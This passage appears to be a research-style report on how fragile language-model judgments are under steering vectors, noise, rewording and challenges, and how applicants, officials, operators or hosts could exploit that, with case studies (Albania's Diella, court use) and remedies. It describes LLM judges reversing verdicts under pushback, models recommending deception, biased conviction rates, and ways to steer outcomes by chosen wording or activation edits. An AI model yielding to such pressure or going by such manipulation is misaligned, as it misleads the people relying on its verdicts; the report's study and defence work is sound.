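Asking for one framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the rival's, for a combined difference of 0.75 to 1 point. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors, however, produced scores within a few hundredths of a point of each other and, in many cases, the same reply word for word. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length was specific to its framework. The rest mostly represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, which both instructions contained.

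If the policy audit built its vectors by contrasting texts about a theme with neutral texts, the relevant and irrelevant vectors may also have shared a large component. The way the vectors were built would then explain the similar flip rates. The method doesn't always have this effect, since it did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one.

A vector can also favor a particular answer word. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They made the vectors from examples in which the desired answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for some of these labels than for others, and on several sets they shifted the models away from the desired answer for nearly half of the questions. An irrelevant vector might therefore flip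 a policy decision because it favors "yes". Asking whether to reject the policy, as well as whether to adopt it, would reveal this.

The effect of framing fits an explanation based on decision margins, meaning how strongly a model favors one option over another. If some framings leave the model with a small margin, adding a vector to its activations will flip its decisions mainly under those framings, whatever concept the vector represents.

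Flip rates are also a poor test of whether judgments rest on relevant considerations. A vector for public health might strengthen a decision to require vaccination, in which case the decision would not flip even though the concept had the influence it should. A better test would check whether each relevant vector moves decisions toward the policies its concept supports, and whether the irrelevant vectors move them in no consistent direction.

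### Random pushes of the same length

Most random pushes should have little effect, for geometric reasons. Gemma 4 31B represents each token at each layer with a list of 5,376 numbers. In a space with *n* dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given direction is typically about 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.014 here. By the formula above, a random push typically has to be roughly 73 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to change the margin by the same amount.

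*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved models' activations from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed over long stretches, then shifted quickly at a boundary. Randomly initialized models had no stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed more when its activations were pushed in the direction of the difference between two real activations than when they were pushed in a random direction.

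*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) controls for length more carefully. The researchers rotated the activations toward a chosen direction without changing their length. They compared three baselines, including random directions, with three kinds of direction that may represent concepts. The model resisted rotation toward some directions better than others.

Random vectors are a necessary but weak control, because almost any vector made from real text may have more effect than a random one, whether or not the concept it is named for causes the effect. An audit also needs vectors for competing concepts, built in the same way.

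### Which displacements change an answer

Rewording a question also shifts the model's activations. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026) examined which of these shifts reverse an answer. The researchers used exam questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. For 72 such failures, they moved the activations at the end of the prompt, at layer 54 of 64, halfway back to their values under the original wording. The method resembles the patching of reworded political statements, but adds a comparison with random shifts of the same size.

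| Push | Average change in margin | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway back to the original activations | +2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random direction | +0.013 | 2.8% |
| Random direction at right angles to the correction | −0.005 | 1.6% |

The effect of a correction also depended on the layer. When the researchers used shorter corrections of equal length at several layers, the margin improved by only 0.02 at layer 40, but by 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. In an audit, equally strong vectors injected at different layers should therefore produce different flip rates, even if they represent the same concept.

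In another experiment, the researchers changed the direction of a displacement and kept its size. They compared the gap between the reworded and original activations at layer 52 with the gap at layer 54, and split the later gap into two parts:

gap at layer 54 = (1 + q) × gap at layer 52 + sideways part

The number *q* measures how much the existing gap grows or shrinks, and the sideways part is at right angles to that gap. For each of 44 questions, the researchers took one rewrite that the model got wrong and one that it got right. They swapped the sideways directions of the two rewrites but kept each one's *q* and sideways length.

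This turned 34.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with about 1.1% for random sideways directions. It also corrected 75% of the wrong answers, compared with roughly 39% for random directions. Two displacements of the same size can therefore have very different effects. Random directions may correct a larger share of wrong answers than they break of right ones because a wrong answer often depends on a specific harmful direction, so almost any replacement helps, while most replacements leave a right answer unchanged.

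No single harmful direction seems to work for every question. In a later test with new questions, the researchers presented the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. An attacker who found a harmful direction for one version of a question might therefore have to find another if the options are reordered.

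Adding random vectors to the activations at layer 38 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B strongly disrupted answers that had stayed the same under rewording. Whether a random vector changes the answers depends on the model, the layer and the vector's length, so each audit needs its own random controls. All of these results come from questions with correct answers, and policy judgments may have smaller margins between answers.

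### Noise added while a model reasons

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters moral dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth will cost the user a raise. The researchers added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the activations of one layer in each model. The noise vector was only 2% as long as the activation vector, but they added noise for every token that the model wrote, for up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

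Noise switched recommendations from deception to honesty significantly more often than from honesty to deception. When the models had to answer immediately, and so received noise only once, it mostly had no effect. The one clear exception was Gemma 3 12B on one of the two sets of dilemmas. Small disturbances that don't change an immediate answer can therefore matter when they accumulate during a long deliberation.

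Yuan and colleagues believe that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions among the possible activations, so a model leaves them more easily. However, deceptive recommendations could flip more often partly because they are less common. If a model recommends honesty on some dilemma in 80% of its runs, a new run will disagree with a deceptive recommendation 80% of the time and with an honest one only 20% of the time, even without noise. Yuan and colleagues did find that deceptive recommendations flipped more often when they drew new answers without noise. If the models also sampled their reasoning in the noise test, the flip rates without noise are the baseline for each kind of recommendation, and only the excess over them is an effect of the noise.

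To test the explanation more directly, the researchers took pairs of last-layer activations that led to the same answer, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the probability of that answer ever fell below one half. In Gemma 3 12B, it stayed above one half on all 192 paths between honest answers but on only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. This fits the idea that the regions of activations that produce deceptive answers are smaller or have gaps.

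The researchers then added noise scaled to the full length of the activations, and the two counts for Gemma were 191 and 161. Olmo 3 7B was less robust. The same noise reduced its share of intact honest paths from 100% to 87% and of intact deceptive paths from 50% to 38%. The noise was added in the last layer, so it could not build up through later layers. Noise of the same length would probably have a larger effect earlier in the model.

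### Measuring sensitivity to gender and race

The white-box audit by Cyberey and colleagues replaces the flip rate with a slope, which also registers shifts too small to change a decision. It works as follows:

1. Make a vector for gender or race from texts unrelated to the decision. Scale it so that strengths of −1 and 1 match the two ends of the range that the model shows on a separate set of such texts.
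2. Remove explicit mentions of gender or race from the test case, or replace them with neutral terms.
3. Run the model on the case. At the vector's layer, measure how far the activations point along the vector compared with those for neutral texts, and subtract that amount.
4. Add the vector back at 11 strengths from −1 to 1, and record the model's output each time.
5. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

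Steps 3 and 4 amount to

new activations = old activations − p × u + λ × v

where *v* is the scaled vector, *u* is the same vector with its length set to 1, *p* is the amount already present and λ is the chosen strength. If the rate of convictions in a simulated trial were 40% at λ = −1, 50% at 0 and 60% at 1, the slope would be 10 points.

Cyberey and colleagues used such a trial, in which the only evidence was a sentence the defendant said or wrote. They had 500 pairs of sentences with the same content, one sentence in African American English and the other in the English that most white Americans use. Their black-box test compared the conviction rates for the two dialects. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, they describe the difference as about 2.5 points, while the slope for race was about 20.

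They also repeated both tests in another form. The new black-box test stated the defendant's race outright, and the new white-box test used a vector from texts in which people wrote as members of their own or another race. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants:

| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Slope, dialect vector | Slope, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
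| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Saul's slope fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second vector. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The other models' slopes changed by about half a point at most. Steering toward the Black end of the race vector raised Saul's conviction rate with both vectors, but the size of the increase depended on how the researchers made the vector.

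The slope and the black-box result also measure different things, so both could be right. The slope is the effect of moving a full unit along the race vector, whereas the black-box test compares ordinary sentences, which may lie close together on that scale. If the two dialects differed by an average of 0.15 units, a slope of 20 would produce a difference of 3 points in the black-box test. The black-box result would then describe the bias in a typical case, and the slope would show how much worse the bias could get in a text with a stronger racial signal.

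Stating the race outright made all four models convict Black defendants less often. Perhaps their training taught them to avoid open discrimination, and they overcorrected. An auditor who used only this test would have reported a bias in the opposite direction from the one the slopes showed.

Cyberey and colleagues used credit scoring to test whether real text can produce the effect that a slope measures. With Llama 3.1, the gender vector had a slope of −5.1 points, meaning that steering toward the feminine end made the model predict bad credit less often. Writing "female" or "male" in the profile made a difference of only 0.7 points. The difference was 4.3 points with first names given to only one sex, and 1.3 points with names given to one sex at least 90% of the time. Ordinary text can therefore produce a difference nearly as large as the slope, though names given to only one sex may also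 differ in ethnicity or generation.

On the credit task, the researchers also checked whether steering disrupted the rest of the decision. They calculated how much of the variation in the predictions was due to each of the applicant's other facts, such as credit history and employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07, so the gender vector evidently didn't disrupt the rest of the decision. The method also doesn't find bias everywhere. On college admissions and medical questions, most models showed a difference of less than one point in the black-box test, and the slopes were similarly small. A comparison with vectors for other personal traits would show whether the effects are specific to gender and race.

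### Emotion vectors on a voting questionnaire

Emotion is a good irrelevant factor to test, because a cheerful or angry mood is no reason to judge a tax differently. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues) tested emotion vectors on the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application, which ranks parties by how closely they match the user's answers. People used it more than 21 million times for the 2021 federal election, according to *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024).

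Steering Mistral 7B with vectors for positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. But the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. In the rewording experiments, too, models' overall political leanings were steadier than their answers to single questions.

Hollbeck and colleagues also made a vector for the contrast between judging acts by rules and by consequences. It shifted Mistral's answers on a test of moral reasoning as intended, but had no comparable effect on either of two political questionnaires. Emotions therefore influenced this model's policy answers more than a style of moral reasoning did, although moral reasoning is arguably more relevant. This result agrees with the audit of policy decisions, but it comes from a single small model.

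Two other models hardly changed their answers, which were locked on 89% of the statements for Qwen2.5 7B and 95% for Gemma 2 9B. But a vector that has little effect on a model doesn't rule out that another may change its answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) steered the same Gemma model with a vector for political ideology, and the probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed between 80% and 96%. Steering can also make some models refuse to answer more often.

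### Rounding, batching and compressed weights

A model's activations can also change without anyone tampering with them. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down each time. But it would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations for each token.

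A company that runs a model processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is a major reason why models give varying answers at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts that the company's researchers found the usual explanation, rounding on parallel processors, to be incomplete. The calculation can be repeatable for any given batch, but users can't control which batch their request is in.

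Later work supports this account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls variation between batches the most common source of numerical noise. The paper examined thousands of replies collected from OpenAI's models with the random seed fixed, and found that replies to the same request diverged only occasionally, at a small number of tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that a model can produce different text at temperature 0 depending on whether it processes a prompt alone or in a batch, again because of near ties between the top two scores.

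The number format affects how large the disturbance is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Predicted probabilities fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much with BF16 as with FP16. We would expect about this much difference, because FP16 keeps three more binary digits of each number, so its rounding steps are one-eighth the size.

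Rounding is harmless for a one-word verdict with a clear margin. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has less effect on models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and on models that write short answers, which have fewer tokens that could change. If rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token, a one-token verdict would almost never change, but a 2,000-token deliberation would change somewhere about 18% of the time. Most of these changes would probably only affect the phrasing, but some could lead to a different conclusion.

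Software can prevent these variations by always adding numbers in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical outputs on every run, regardless of the batch. This makes a judgment repeatable but not more robust, since a typo can still reverse a near tie.

Compressing a model changes its weights as well as its activations. Companies often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With four bits, for instance, each weight in a group can take only 16 values. The resulting errors are the same on every run, unlike the effects of batching, so asking the question again will not reveal them.

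There is little direct evidence on how compression affects judgments. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open model has performed differently when different companies ran it. Differences in quantization could explain this, but so could differences in prompt templates and software. To isolate the effect of compression, researchers could run the original and compressed versions of one model on the same computer with the same policy questions, and count how many verdicts differ.

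## What unstable judgments offer to someone who wants to influence them

A verdict can change after a typo without anyone being able to control it. Suppose a city uses a model to decide on building permits, and the model approves a certain application at random in one run out of ten. The outcome depends partly on luck, which is unfair, but nothing the applicant does will improve the odds.

The applicant can steer the judgment only if some change to the file moves the verdict in a known direction. For example, one sentence about which age group a good assistant would save could push DeepSeek V3.2 almost entirely toward saving either group. A sentence like that would stand out in a permit application. But using one political side's usual term for a policy also moved models toward that side, and few reviewers would notice that choice of words.

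The flip rate can be the same whether an edit changes verdicts at random or steers them in one direction. Suppose the model approves 50 of 100 applications, and an edit flips 20 verdicts. If 10 flip each way, the model still approves 50. If 18 of the 20 flip from denial to approval, it approves 66.

Meaningless text was about as likely to help a model on an exam question as to hurt it, so nobody could have guessed its effect in advance. But each model reacted to such text on much the same questions every time. Someone who can test a text on the same model beforehand can therefore learn its effect and use it.

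### What each party can change

Four parties can affect a model's verdict on a file:

| Party | What it can change | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The text of the file | The file |
| Official who puts the case to the model | The question and the protocol, such as the answer options | A log of every query, including discarded ones |
| Operator who sets up the system | The standing instructions and the choice of model | The instructions in force that day |
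| Host who runs the model on its computers | The activations and weights | A trusted copy of the model to compare |

An applicant has the least access to the model and leaves the clearest record of any attempt to influence it. An official can have a large effect without changing the file. In the insurance disputes, changing only the format of the question changed many verdicts, and adding two options to a form changed the amount of an opioid that models prescribed. An operator can also affect verdicts by choosing where to put the instructions. GPT-4.1 changed many of its verdicts on quarrels when the same instructions were moved to the system message.

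A host can alter a decision without leaving any sign in the text, as the concept-injection experiments did. But those experiments counted flips in any direction, so they don't show how well a host could steer a decision toward a chosen outcome. A host also hardly needs an unstable model, because it could swap in a different one.

The same goes for an operator, who could instruct the model to favor one company. Instability appeals to a dishonest insider because it offers deniability. An order to favor a company is evidence of corruption if an investigator finds it, but a harmless-looking instruction with the same effect can pass for an ordinary choice of words.

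### Choosing among ten wordings

Surface edits to the Reddit posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average. That sounds low, but someone who dislikes a verdict may be able to try several wordings and keep the one that works. If each wording has a 7.5% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.075)^10 = 0.54

So ten tries would reach 54% of cases.

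This calculation assumes that every case is equally easy to flip. If instead 15% of cases flip half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 7.5%, but ten tries will flip almost exactly 15% of cases at least once, because nearly all the cases that can flip will have done so by then. An intermediate possibility, which also averages 7.5%, is that 5% of cases flip half the time, 50% flip a tenth of the time and 45% never flip.

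| Wordings tried | All cases equally fragile | Intermediate | 15% of cases fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 54% | 38% | 15% |
| 30 | 90% | 53% | 15% |

In general,

share of cases reached after *k* tries = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the chance that one wording flips a given case, and the average runs over all cases. For a fixed average flip rate and independent tries, the share is highest when all cases are equally fragile. The 54% is therefore an upper limit.

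The evidence suggests that some judgments are easier to change than others. Judgments about ambiguous quarrels flipped most, and in the tests with meaningless text, a fifth of the questions accounted for most of the change. However, passages of different lengths affected different questions, so someone who varies the kind of change might reach cases that ten similar edits would miss. GPT-3.5, an old model, contradicted itself on 37% of political propositions when researchers introduced each one in ten ways.

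Anyone who buys or regulates such a system should therefore ask how the flips are distributed across cases. With the same average of 7.5%, a model might be open to influence on half of its cases or on only about 15% of them. An applicant whose case is among that fragile 15% will almost certainly get the desired verdict within ten tries, so the average is no guide to that applicant's chances. A tester can estimate the distribution by giving the model many wordings of each case and reporting how many cases flip never, sometimes or often.

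The arithmetic also holds only if the person sees each verdict before choosing. An applicant who can submit only once and can't test wordings first has a 7.5% chance of a flip, and if the original wording would have won, the flip makes them lose. Testing on a different model may not help much, because meaningless text affected different questions in different models.

An official who can query the model repeatedly, file one answer and discard the rest without leaving a record has much more influence than an outsider. The official can exploit even purely random variation, which gives an outsider no control. If a model gives the less common verdict 10% of the time, asking the identical question ten times will produce that verdict at least once in 65% of cases.

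### Verdicts that reverse when challenged

Repeating a question is a poor test of how a model will respond to someone who argues with it. Dutta and Moharir demonstrated this in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (June 2026), using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges. The models chose the better of two chatbot answers to the same prompt, for 100 pairs of answers. Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs.

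After each verdict, the researchers asked the judge again in one of several ways, always at temperature 0. Repeating the identical prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They also challenged the judge by expressing doubt, reporting that outside experts disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers. When the challenge favored the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. The appeal to experts reversed the most, at 74%.

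A judge should sometimes change its mind, but these reversals had little to do with whether the first verdict was good. The judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't. Since most first verdicts matched, 64% of the reversals moved away from what people preferred. If the judges had reversed verdicts at random, the share would have been about 68%.

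Dutta and Moharir also ran a second test to find out whether a challenger can choose the outcome. They assigned the favored answer without regard to the judge's first verdict, so that the challenge sometimes supported the answer that the judge had already picked. They then calculated

steering = share of verdicts for the favored answer after the challenge − share after a neutral request

The result was −1.8 percentage points, so on balance the challenges did not move verdicts toward the favored answer. But 19.4% of verdicts reversed. The published figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of their verdicts when the challenge favored the other answer, and about 21% when it favored the answer they had chosen. They may have responded to any challenge as if it signaled a mistake.

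Dutta and Moharir conclude that the main weakness is that judgments can be reversed, rather than that they can be steered toward an arbitrary target. This distinction offers little protection when only two verdicts are possible, because any reversal makes the losing bidder the winner. The winning bidder can keep quiet. If only losers object and the judge reverses under any challenge, the last bidder to object wins.

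Someone who can decide when a conversation ends can also exploit this instability by stopping when the verdict suits them. In a sequence of challenges to 59 verdicts, 10% of the verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to experts, and 19% after a further argument.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the challenge favored the rejected answer, the two tests should have given similar results, but the reversal rates were 49% and about 18%, so something other than the choice of target must have differed. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models may be harder to sway. The weakness matters only where an interested party can talk to the judge after the verdict, which many automated judging systems don't allow.

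### Albania's procurement assistant

The best-known plan to use a language model in public decisions comes from Albania. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts.

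Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online portal, e-Albania. Kayser-Bril noted in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree of September 19 made Rama responsible for Diella, and added that the system wasn't really part of the government. In February 2026, Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was technically still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

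Work on a larger role is under way. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set the goal of bringing AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Albanian government notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the Media and Information Agency. In a speech published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that the government is ready to start building a new electronic procurement system and that Diella would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The government says people will continue to make the decisions.

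Under this plan, Diella would fill a virtual file for each company from more than 40 public registers, so companies wouldn't have to collect documents for each bid. This would reduce what an applicant can change, since a company can't reword its own tax record. But the company would still write its offer, and officials would still draft the specifications that the offer has to meet.

The system's developer, operator and host have more access to it than any bidder. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI also oversees the system, so it is the operator too. If the model runs on Microsoft's or OpenAI's servers, that company is the host.

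IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an inquiry by a network of investigative journalists, reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favor of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still open in August, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. The allegations show why a security test for such a system must cover insiders as well as bidders, though they are not evidence about the model's reliability. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An audit would need to include the instructions and every query, as well as the final verdicts, to reveal pressure from insiders.

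### Judges who consult chatbots

Judge Newsom, a federal judge in the United States, has already cited language models in published opinions. After asking models about "landscaping" in the trampoline dispute, he consulted them again in *U.S. v. Deleon*, where the question was whether threatening someone with a gun counts as having "physically restrained" them. In the later opinion, he described a more limited role for the models, as one aid alongside dictionaries.

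Purushothama and colleagues warn that parties with an interest in the outcome could exploit the models' sensitivity to the format of a question. A lawyer could try several questions and quote only the helpful answer. But the opposing lawyer, unlike a losing bidder, can run the same model with another wording and show the court the result. This makes steering harder to hide in a public dispute than in an office where one official queries the model alone. The protection is lost if a judge consults a model in private and doesn't publish the question.

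### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

People are also swayed by framing, so the fair comparison is with the officials a model would assist or replace. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel argue that models only need to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. A lawyer can choose whichever dictionary favors the client, too. Models also have an advantage over officials, because a tester can give a model thousands of trial files before it decides a real one.

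A model's weaknesses are easier to exploit repeatedly than an official's. Wording that impresses one official may annoy the next, and nobody can test wordings on an official a hundred times, as they could on a model. If every office uses the same model with the same instructions, wording that works in one will probably work in the others. Comparing a single decision by a model with one by an official would not show this difference in scale.

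Human review is a second defense. It should stop an absurd award but is weaker against a plausible one, and the judges that Dutta and Moharir tested gave reviewers little warning. After reversing a verdict, the judges usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the original. A reviewer who saw only the final verdict would find a coherent argument for it. The judges also rated their confidence between 70 and 100 on every verdict, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would probably have sent none.

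Flips that happen mainly in close cases may do little harm if they are random, but they can do more if someone steers them. When two bids are almost equally good, the public loses little if the slightly worse one wins. Suppose two firms compete for 1,000 contracts, and in 150 of them the bids are so close that the wording decides the winner. Random flips would give each firm about 75 of the 150. A firm that can steer the model could win all 150, and each award would look reasonable on its own. The public might still get acceptable work, but the other firm would lose about 75 contracts for no good reason, and honest firms might stop bidding.

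Not all reversals happen in close cases. Initial disagreement between the two judges suggests that a pair was close. Under challenge, 75% of verdicts reversed on pairs where the judges had initially disagreed, and 43% reversed on pairs where they had agreed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include certain systems in education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to a European Parliament release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The release does not mention awarding public contracts, so the Act might not cover a system like Diella even if Albania joins the EU, which it hopes to do by 2030.

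The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. The article sets no maximum flip rate, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

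Much will depend on those methods. A provider could read "consistently" as requiring steady average accuracy, which a model can achieve even while many individual verdicts flip in both directions. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare how often rewording changes a verdict.

Another paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs. This clearly covers a hacker, but it may not cover an official who rephrases the question or an operator who edits the instructions, because both are authorized to do so. It is also unclear whether it covers an applicant who words a file cleverly. The same paragraph calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake". If two verdicts on a case are both defensible,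 a lawyer could argue that the model made no mistake.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing
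- August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under EU product-safety law

A system already in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the providers and the authorities that use them must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same.

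## Experiments that try to make judgments steadier

Letting a model reason before it answers made it much less sensitive to meaningless text, but did little to steady its judgments about quarrels. Researchers have therefore tested other remedies, including combining several answers, passing doubtful cases to a person, retraining the model, and asking the user for more information.

### Averaging over several wordings

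Suppose a model rates a policy from 1 to 7, and its ratings vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging the ratings from *k* independent wordings divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so nine wordings reduce it to 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. But if all nine use one side's term for the policy, and that term raises every rating by a point, the average will also be a point higher.

In practice, wordings will often share part of their effect. If *r* is the average correlation between their deviations, then

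standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one wording × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*)

With *r* = 0.4, nine wordings only reduce 0.6 to 0.41, and no number of wordings can bring it below 0.38.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for the errors of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. One model's answers to several wordings of a question may share even more errors, since the same weights produce every answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise found that where models differ from human judgments in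 the same way, averaging more of them only brings the result closer to their shared mistake.

Averaging can still help. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of the instructions for scoring texts. They combined the scores in several ways and correlated the results with human scores on three datasets:

| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five | Consensus only | Consensus, otherwise average |
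|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A consensus means that more than half of the wordings produced the same score. Using only the cases with a consensus appears to work best, but it leaves out the difficult ones. On tasks with a rating scale, 41% of cases had no consensus. When the researchers used averages for those cases, the method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. They didn't compare five wordings with five sampled answers to one wording, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

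Asking a model to judge a case in five wordings takes five times as many calls as asking once. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) averaged up to five judges and found that adding the second reduced bias more than adding any later one, so a small group may be enough. Subasic and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict which cases need more wordings, and estimate that it cuts the average from five calls to about two. That estimate assumes every case is stable. On rating-scale tasks, where the original wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time, the program's published error rates imply an average of about three calls.

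### Passing unstable cases to a person

If three wordings lead to approval and two to denial, a system can report the split or refer the case to a person instead of issuing a verdict. It then needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Following the approach in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a tester could set one like this:

1. Collect cases that people have already decided.
2. Give each case an uncertainty score, such as the share of wordings that disagree with the majority.
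3. Choose the highest threshold at which the error rate among the remaining cases stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, with an allowance for chance.
4. On new cases, issue a verdict only if the score is at or below the threshold.

A strict threshold for agreement can send people many items that the models already judged correctly. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If people reviewed the other 681 items, they could correct 251 wrong majority verdicts, but the remaining 430 were already right. The unanimous verdicts would still contain 29 errors.

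If people decide the cases that a model judges inconsistently, a steadier model leaves them less work. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, two Gemma models chose the better of two arguments, with each pair shown in both orders. The 4-billion-parameter model had no consistent preference on 33.5% of pairs, and the 31-billion-parameter model on 10.7%. Where their preferences were consistent, the two models agreed with human raters about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%). The larger model would therefore save a lot of human work, but about a fifth of its consistent preferences would still differ from the human ones.

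The share of cases a system refers also depends on whether the instability is spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases. Suppose a system tries five wordings of each case and refers the case unless the verdicts are unanimous. If each wording has a 7.5% chance of giving the less common verdict on every case, the system refers 32% of cases. If each wording is equally likely to give either verdict on 15% of cases, and the verdict never changes on the rest, the average is still 7.5%, but the system refers only 14% of cases, all of them close.

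When judgments have no answer key, the threshold can't be set by counting errors. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a paper on content moderation, set it using disagreement among people instead. It tried thresholds from 0.60 to 0.85 on a separate set of posts and chose 0.72, which best identified the quarter of posts that human raters disagreed about most. This method sends the cases people find contentious to a person, and it doesn't require deciding which side is right.

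These methods depend on new cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. An applicant who can test many versions of a file might submit one that produces the desired verdict in every wording, so the system would not refer it.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Training could make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start with a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and a second version in which the user says they like a wrong answer. One method records the model's reply to the plain question and trains the model to give the same reply to the second version. The other trains the model's activations on the two versions to match, by reducing the squared distance between them at every layer over the final stretch of text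 that both versions share.

Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers also copied the activations from the plain question into the version with the user's suggestion. This raised the share of answers that didn't follow the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to match those activations raised it to 64%, less than half the improvement from copying.

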